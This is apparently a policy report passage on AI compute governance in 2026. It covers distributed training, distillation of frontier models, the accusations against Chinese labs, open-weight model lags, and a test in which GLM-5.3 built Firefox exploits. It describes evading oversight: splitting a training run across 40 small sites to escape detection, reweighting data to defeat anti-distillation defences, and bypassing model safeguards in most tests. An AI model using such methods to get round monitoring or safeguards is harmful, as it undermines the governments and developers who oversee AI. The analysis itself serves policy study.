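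AI might also take over the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that improve AI could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. They did in 49% of his simulations. The speed of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. If progress does accelerate this way, a limit on chips would stop constraining capability much sooner than past trends suggest. But his model leaves out the compute that experiments use, which is the bottleneck the Chicago team describes. The 49% is therefore probably too high if most good ideas need large-scale tests.

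### Training across distant sites

Developers can also avoid needing a single large cluster by spreading one training run across many sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before merging its changes with the other sites', instead of exchanging results after every step. This requires so little communication that the sites can be connected over the internet.

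Prime Intellect used a version of this in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. By the standard formula, this took about 6 × 10²² operations. In 2026, a project called Covenant-72B also trained over the internet, using nearly 5 × 10²³ operations to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The largest conventional runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025, so distributed training is at least 200 times behind in compute. But Covenant-72B used more than the 2.8 × 10²³ operations needed to match a 10²⁵-operation model after two years in which the compute required fell sixfold each year. Neither project was trying to hide, and both relied on volunteers or partners who already had data-center chips.

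A developer who wanted to hide could split 3,200 H100s across 40 buildings, with 80 chips in each. Each site would draw only about 0.1 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the occasional data exchanges between sites could pass for ordinary business traffic. Detection by size therefore fails for a run of around 10²⁵ operations, if the developer accepts slower training and the work of running 40 sites. It still works fairly well at the frontier, because a run on 100,000 chips would need 1,250 such buildings, and everyone who bought, installed and repaired the machines would have to keep the project secret.

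Spreading chips across several sites doesn't reduce the number a developer needs, so sales records still matter. But under a ban on large clusters, a state could train one model across many sites that are each within the limit. A treaty could count linked sites together, as the American rule on overseas data centers does, but inspectors would need to know which sites are linked.

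## Distillation and the control of access to models

A developer short of chips can also rely on another company's chips for some of the computing through distillation, in which it puts questions to a stronger model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. The teacher's owner has already paid for a huge training run, and it supplies the machines that generate the answers. Chip export controls don't cover the transaction, because the developer receives only text.

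### From the teacher's answers to the student's weights

The original form of distillation, published in 2015, taught the student to match the probability the teacher gave to each possible output. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't reveal those probabilities. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers therefore train on the text the teacher produces.

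Developers begin by choosing up to about a million prompts. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says getting good prompts is often the hardest part. Developers then collect the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and discard any that are wrong or garbled. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but a person or another model has to grade other answers. Finally, the student learns to predict the remaining text token by token, as in any other training.

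DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. According to The Sequence's *The Trace* (2026), it had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and used them to fine-tune six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on these six models, yet the 32-billion-parameter model began to solve competition mathematics.

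In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a former Alibaba engineer says the attraction of distillation is that the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly. The report describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They could use the same file to train every later model, or give it to somebody else, without querying o1 again.

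CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists other ways to use a teacher model. The teacher can clean a developer's existing data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grades are harder to reuse than answers because each grade applies to only one attempt by one student.

### What a student learns

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with three billion parameters, on reasoning text from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. They tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, its score rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.43%, so nearly all the improvement came from seeing the steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on the reasoning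 text, not far above the 11.25% it reached from answers alone.

A model that starts at 0.76% probably isn't writing out its working, and it can learn to do that quickly from examples. The competition problems require more than that, and a model this small may not have the capacity. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) supports that explanation. The teacher was a model inside a scaffold that called it up to 85 times per problem, and the student was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and no scaffold. The student stayed well below the teacher even with more or cleaner data, longer training, or adjustments to all its weights, but a student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher. More calls nearly always improved the teacher's results but didn't clearly improve the small student's, so a developer can't count on distilling the benefits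 of a teacher's heavy inference into a small model.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that small models can struggle to learn from reasoning written by much stronger ones, even when all of it is correct. Lambert reports that teams building open reasoning models have had trouble switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

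Distillation helps most when a developer enters an area where it has little data of its own. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A set of good answers would give a Chinese developer a starting point, but much work would remain.

A distilled model doesn't inherit the safeguards of the model it learned from. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training text contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, since general reasoning is useful for most tasks.

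### The chips a student still needs

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers takes very little compute. Epoch AI has estimated R1's fine-tuning data at 6.4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student once on that much text takes:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

A single server with eight H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed, could finish in four and a half days.

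But the student must already be a competent model. Pre-training it on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as the distillation. DeepSeek didn't have to pre-train its six students because Alibaba and Meta had published the weights. A developer that wants a new base model still needs the computing power to pre-train it.

Reinforcement learning also takes chips, and Lambert thinks this is why distillation matters less than it used to. The student has to try problems itself and learn from its own successes and failures. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's attempts can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that distils from other models, likewise describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start" for the reinforcement learning that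 brings the real leaps in ability. Running each copy of the finished student takes as many chips as running any other model of its design.

Distillation still saves a developer the compute needed to generate its training data. Lambert's institute used millions of GPU hours, many of them donated, on a supercomputer and in the cloud to produce synthetic data for its open model Olmo 3. A Chinese company can buy the same kind of data by the token, which is why he calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute".

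Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting a model's abilities at scale requires advanced chips. But collecting the model's answers and fine-tuning on them take hardly any chips. The argument applies much better to the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards and to serving the finished model to millions of people.

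### The accusations of 2026

In that article, published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it doesn't sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated the rest at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on all 400 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which about 77 H100s could do in 90 days.

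In June, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported, the company told US senators that Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges since April through 25,000 fake accounts. By September its figures were far higher:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
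| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, which Reuters rounded to nearly 200 million. The total is twelve times February's, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding such traffic. Not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off the replies as their own models' work, and kept some of them for training. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up data it had already collected.

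The US government made broader claims the same month. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running such campaigns. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

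Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so DeepSeek could only have used GPT-5 for later versions.

Reuters reported in November on its review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Much of the material was openly published research. Alibaba's researchers, for instance, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The review shows that distillation from American models is routine in China and has spread from universities into industry. But most of the projects it describes are small, and they don't confirm Anthropic's counts. In the government documents, officials encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper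 for manufacturers, but did not tell anyone to distil American models.

### Denials, and how much distillation explains

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all complained of distillation, and all three compete with the companies Anthropic named. Anthropic has also long campaigned for export controls. The Chinese companies and officials who deny the charges have just as much at stake. Anthropic's numbers come from its own logs, which outsiders can't inspect.

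The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 22, five days after its launch, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Claude Fable 5 (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). The September advisory repeated the charge. Moonshot had already rejected similar rumours. Huang Zhenxin, head of its enterprise business, said that K3's performance came from an original architecture and not from copying existing models (李, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 2026).

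Several people outside Moonshot also doubt the American account. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked Moonshot for releasing K3's weights but conceded that distillation could not account for the model's performance. Even Anthropic wrote in its September report that Moonshot's requests went mainly to older Opus models.

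None of this proves that Moonshot didn't use Claude data. A company can design a new architecture, pre-train a model from scratch and still fine-tune it on answers from another company's model. Huang's denial that K3 was a copy does not rule this out.

K3's quality doesn't show whether it was distilled either, because a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. In *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*, a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, Hu Dingkun (2026) argued that nobody gets top marks by copying homework. A White House memorandum in April had assumed much the same, that distilled models can't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this and cites the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model, which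 was once better than the company's larger Opus, partly, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled it well.

Chinese officials mostly defend distillation. When American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July, their counterparts called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. In September, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported a commerce ministry statement that American companies distil Chinese models too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, at least one American company, Thinking Machines, did use data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model. But Moonshot publishes that model for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.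 Distillation itself is legal, and the American complaint rests on broken terms of service and fraudulent accounts.

Estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers differ widely. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS says nobody can settle this by measurement because that would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS infers that the gains must be large because capable companies in a highly competitive market put so much effort into distillation. But a cheap method can be worth a lot of effort without being the main source of a model's ability. Although there is strong evidence that distillation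 is widespread, the case that Chinese AI depends mainly on it is much weaker.

### Defences

To detect distillation, developers check what customers ask, who they appear to be, where their traffic comes from and how they behave over time. Anthropic uses classifiers to spot suspicious patterns, bans accounts, and requires some customers to prove their identity. It also shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. American companies share some of what they learn with each other. An analysis from Fudan University quotes Bloomberg as calling this a "rare collaboration".

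Customers can hide behind intermediaries that resell access and mix many people's requests. A cloud company that hosts another developer's model may see customers' traffic but have promised them not to show it to that developer. CNAS adds that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law slows sharing between companies. Bans don't stop access for long, either. Anthropic said that when it closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

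The September advisory recommended that companies also alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. Allouah and colleagues analysed this as a game. Let v be how much an answer would help the student. The teacher's best defence multiplies the probability of giving each answer by e^(−λv), which makes the most instructive answers rarer. The student's best reply multiplies the weight of each answer in training by e^(ηv). Here λ and η are larger the further each side is willing to depart from its normal behaviour. Together the two changes come to:

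e^(−λv) × e^(ηv) = e^((η − λ)v)

If λ and η are equal and both sides judge usefulness in the same way, the student's reweighting cancels the defence. In practice the student can reweight only the answers it has received, so the teacher keeps some protection. But in tests of leading defences, students that reweighted their data were about 50% more accurate than students that used all of it equally. The defences also take more computing time, which costs money. On the school problems, the team's method took 1.6 times as much computing time as ordinary answering, and the best earlier one took 2.9 times as much. The team also found that a student could still learn a good deal from summaries, so they don't solve the problem either.

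Still, defences have had some effect. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the model's stronger safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which Zhipu's staff thought were less well protected. Reuters also reported that the American countermeasures helped to delay GLM-5.5, a later Z.AI model. This is better evidence than a count of banned accounts, because it concerns a product. It also fits Anthropic's account of Zhipu using Claude to clean data and judge outputs, since a company that loses access to Claude has to rebuild those steps with another model. But the delay may have had other causes too, and it does not prevent the model's release.

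### Companies as gatekeepers

If a strong model's answers can replace some of the compute a rival lacks, access to that model becomes a chokepoint controlled by the company that runs it. The company can cut off a customer at once, whereas chips stay in use for years after a sale. The surest form of control is not to sell access. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which aren't available to the general public.

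A developer that withholds a model loses the revenue that would pay for the next one. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling access over the internet, and he thinks stopping distillation is far harder than restricting shipments of chips. Intermediaries have even less reason to refuse customers, since they earn money from every request. The US government can't simply control access itself, either. According to CNAS, BIS doesn't treat answering a query over a network as supplying a controlled item, so even putting a Chinese developer on its blacklist might not stop an American company from answering that developer's queries.

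Controlling access to American models is also less effective because developers have other sources of training data. Once a Chinese company has distilled an American model's skills into its own, others can learn from the Chinese model. *TraceForge* (2026) describes producing reasoning data with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms allow it, and reports that excluding all Claude and OpenAI tokens from the student model's training made essentially no difference to the results. Developers could also pay people to write the data. The Zyphra essay argues that China has plenty of experts who could do this, and that companies prefer distillation mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies such as Moonshot than for large ones with rich data of their own.

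When the aim is to slow a rival, controlling access to models works best as an addition to controlling chips. A Chinese developer cut off from a teacher model has to generate more of its data itself, which takes chips it could have used for research or customers. American companies have far more chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and argues that learning from rivals' models helps a company catch up more than it helps it overtake.

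Small groups rarely need to distil a leading model themselves. They can wait for a larger company to do it and publish the student's weights, after which the teacher's owner cannot control who uses the student. Distillation also makes it harder for states to verify a limit on AI development. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice a fine-tuning run that fits on one server, and the records of where its data came from may belong to a company in another country.

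## Open weights and what remains controllable after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own chips and train it further. Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models, and so do some American companies, including Amazon. Users benefit because they can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to a special purpose, and because the developer can't later change their copy or take it away.

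"Open" usually refers only to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for the training data. Someone who downloads a model can therefore use and alter it, but would need their own data and many chips to build its successor.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because anyone who has the file can easily copy it and pass it on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the controls a developer has only while it runs the model itself: watching for misuse, repairing safeguards that fail, banning users and withdrawing the model. A released model does retain its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but users can often reverse this easily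 with a little more training.

Chip controls can affect whether a developer can train a model, but they don't control the weights once it is trained. Training may also use too little compute to reach regulatory thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models when Moonshot released it in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little over half the European threshold and about a quarter of what GPT-4 took in 2023, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4.

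### How far open models lag

Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and researchers express the gap as a delay. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. He uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

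The lag grows daily and then drops with each new release, so an average is more informative than a figure for one date. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average since January 2026 at four months on Epoch AI's index. Mozilla found a similar figure, about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of task that models can complete.

In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 tasks that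 each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The narrowing trend that AISI found may not have lasted. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

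In the latest measurement, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming chip costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It later concluded from this, in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), that any new capability would probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

The one-year estimate may be too short for consumer hardware now that the leading open models have become so large. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk in favour of running AI on one's own machines, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was at least four months behind on AISI's tests, so even this optimistic forecast implies a lag of nearly two years for one chip. For an open model on a rented server, though, the one-year estimate looks cautious.

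### Why the real gap may be wider

Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI thinks small open models are especially likely to owe some of their scores to such tuning. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

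The comparisons also count time from when a closed model goes on sale, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of computer systems, so a measure of publicly available models excludes it.

Testing can also underestimate open models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the ones it tested because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. A determined attacker would make that effort, and could also retrain the model for the attack.

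The lag gives defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic assessment of a competitor's model, reports that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These organisations had about five months before GLM-5.3 made the ability to build complete attacks available to anyone who wanted it.

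### The Firefox test

Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the corrected program, which gives attackers time to study the fix and exploit the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this to Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The Epoch AI team worked offline and imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model only information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to find a working attack.

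For each of the six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The team told Mozilla about one unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in the October 27 release.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic test environment. That comes to about $17,000 for each of the six versions, which is probably closer to what a newcomer would pay for a first success. A similar effort against Google's Chrome also cost around $100,000 but failed. The team cautioned that better prompts or a stronger open model might change that result.

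The $1,000 can be turned into a rough number of operations. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, with 700 billion parameters, so its running costs should be similar:

- Tokens: 1,000 ÷ 46 × 100 million ≈ 2.2 billion
- Operations: 2 × (7 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²¹

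The true figure is probably much lower than 3 × 10²¹ operations, because most models of this size use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. But even 3 × 10²¹ is only about a three-thousandth of the European training threshold, and no existing or proposed limit on compute is close to low enough to cover a job of that size.

How much harm would follow is less clear. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the hacker must still set up a web page and get people to visit it. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that if Mythos had leaked in April, it would have led to more incidents of a familiar kind, not a disaster. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous.

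Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic in the article responds that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Lambert may well be right about the total damage, but even if he is, compute control has little to offer here. If society copes, it will be because software makers fix flaws faster, as the Epoch AI team recommends. Firefox and Chrome already issue weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

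### What a published model needs to run

Ord makes a more hopeful argument in work on inference scaling. Publishing a model's weights gives away less if its ability comes mostly from heavy computation each time someone uses it. Ord imagined a case in which pre-training stays near the level of GPT-4 while developers use a hundred times more inference. Anyone who downloads such a model, or steals the weights of a closed one, avoids the cost of training it but still pays a hundred times more for every task. Ord concluded that open weights would become less useful, less dangerous and less strategically important.

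Pre-training has kept advancing, contrary to what he imagined. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the first open model larger than the original GPT-4. But larger models also need more chips to run, which supports his conclusion for a different reason.

The number of chips needed to run a model depends first on memory. At half a byte per parameter, as in Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.3 would take up 350 gigabytes and Kimi K3 about 1,400. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.3 would fit on one and Kimi K3 on three, with some room left for the text being processed. One such server draws about 10 kilowatts, excluding cooling. Most hobbyists with a gaming computer can't afford such a server, but a small company can, and anyone can rent the equivalent by the token.

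The Firefox test is a fair check of Ord's argument because it used a lot of inference, with the model working for many hours on a single problem. It still cost only $1,000. A task that needed a hundred times as much inference would have cost $100,000, which would deter an amateur but not a well-funded criminal group. That protection would also fade. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, the $100,000 task would cost about $11,000 after two years.

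GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome even though the team spent heavily on inference, which suggests another limit to the argument. Extra computation couldn't fully make up for what the model lacked. In such cases, what an attacker can do depends on the quality of the published weights, so each better release matters a great deal.

Ord's argument is much stronger for large operations. Ten thousand jobs the size of one Firefox attack would cost $10 million. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply that one rack can run about 300 long-context agents, so an operator would need about 33 racks, or 2,400 chips, to keep 10,000 agents running continuously. That is seven times the limit above which American law now requires a licence to supply data centers serving Chinese companies. A million agents would need about 240,000 chips, more than all of SpaceX's Colossus 1. A shortage of chips can therefore still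 slow a rival's economy after the rival has the weights, though it won't stop a few people from carrying out a single attack.

Companies that host open models for paying customers could also refuse harmful work. In the Firefox test, Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai itself, and none blocked anything. The team had described the job as a security exercise, but its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. Stricter checks by hosts would stop careless users, but a more careful group could avoid them by running the model on its own server.

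Open weights also weaken an agreement between states, because a cap on new training runs does not affect a dangerous model that is already public. Inspectors would have to search for small clusters instead, which Barnett thought might be prohibitively difficult.

### Decisions before release

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model just before it publishes the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it held back the weights. KrASIA reported that the company would delay the public release for about two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen safeguards. It would at first offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to selected partners and verified users, according to the report.

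The safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple methods that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The Epoch AI team's experience also suggests the safeguards were weak. A delay can still be useful if software makers spend it using the new model to find and fix flaws in their software, but two weeks is a short time to do that.

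Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to release weights. As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Mozilla's report says the US government considered banning open weights that summer but decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing weights in China.

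### The short life of ECCN 4E091

The United States once wrote an export control on model weights themselves. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The category exempted any model whose weights were already public. BIS reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. The exemption had little practical effect at first, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open models then available, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which was below the limit. It mattered because developers could expect to keep publishing weights when their models grew past the limit.

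BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could download the open one instead. This was sensible, but it meant the control would cover fewer closed models each time open models improved. If BIS had judged power by benchmark scores, a leading closed model would have become exempt about four months after its release, based on the average lag Edwards and Emberson measured between closed and open models.

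BIS never enforced the category, and, as Morrison Foerster notes, the rule of November 19, 2026 formally removed it. The removal does not affect open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the exemption would have covered anyway. But it lifts a legal barrier to sending the weights of the strongest closed models abroad, and leaves the companies that hold those weights mainly responsible for protecting them.

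## How far chip limits still slow Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, although China has received only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. This gap could mean chip controls have failed, or that China would already have caught up without them.

### What a short lag can show

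The lag is less surprising than it looks, because AI improves so fast that even a large shortage of compute puts a developer only months behind. Fivefold yearly growth in the largest training runs and a sixfold yearly saving from better methods are together worth a 30-fold increase in compute each year. Suppose a leader always has d times as much compute as a follower, and the follower learns every new method at once. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after:

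Lag in months = 12 × ln d ÷ ln 30

| Leader's compute, as a multiple of the follower's | Lag |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 4 months |
| 10 | about 8 months |
| 25 | about 11 months |
| 100 | about 16 months |

America's sevenfold advantage in computing power would imply that China lags by about seven months. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of three to ten each year, the implied lag is between six and nine months. The measured lag averages about four months. Distillation and the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle probably explain some of the difference. A country can also concentrate its chips on a few large training runs.

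The lag measures only the gap between each side's best models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would still give it an advantage in using AI across its economy.

We also can't tell from the lag what the controls have achieved, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with free access to chips. Many would still have had less money to spend than their American rivals. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about $11 billion a year from AI, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Moonshot, with about $1 billion, could not have bought as many chips as Anthropic, with $65 billion.

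Lack of money is less of a constraint for China's largest technology companies. Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion of net debt in a single quarter as it bought compute, according to *小微日活3000万*, a Chinese newsletter's account of the company's results (卫夕指北, 2026). Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments, so it paid about 86 billion yuan ($12 billion) in advance. A company that can prepay this much can afford more chips, if someone will sell or rent them to it.

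### What the developers report

Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This implies that Moonshot doesn't expect to find enough capacity in China to replace what it would lose.

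A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is as competitive as the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published it. If every release started two months behind and came six months after the previous one, Moonshot would be five months behind on average and eight months behind just before each release. With a year between releases, those figures rise to eight and fourteen months. A shortage of chips would probably also leave each model further behind at release. Other Chinese developers might fill the gaps with their own releases, but most of them face the same shortage.

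Moonshot is unusually exposed to limits on overseas data centers. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers abroad, which played a vital role in training Kimi K3. The company has already abandoned a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The new American rule on overseas data centers may delay the release of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which is already late, until 2027.

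Tencent made the most direct statement on the record. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that both rented and self-built computing capacity were constrained, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). He said this would inevitably affect training and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly began to cut off long conversations and cap daily use for non-paying users, according to Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026).

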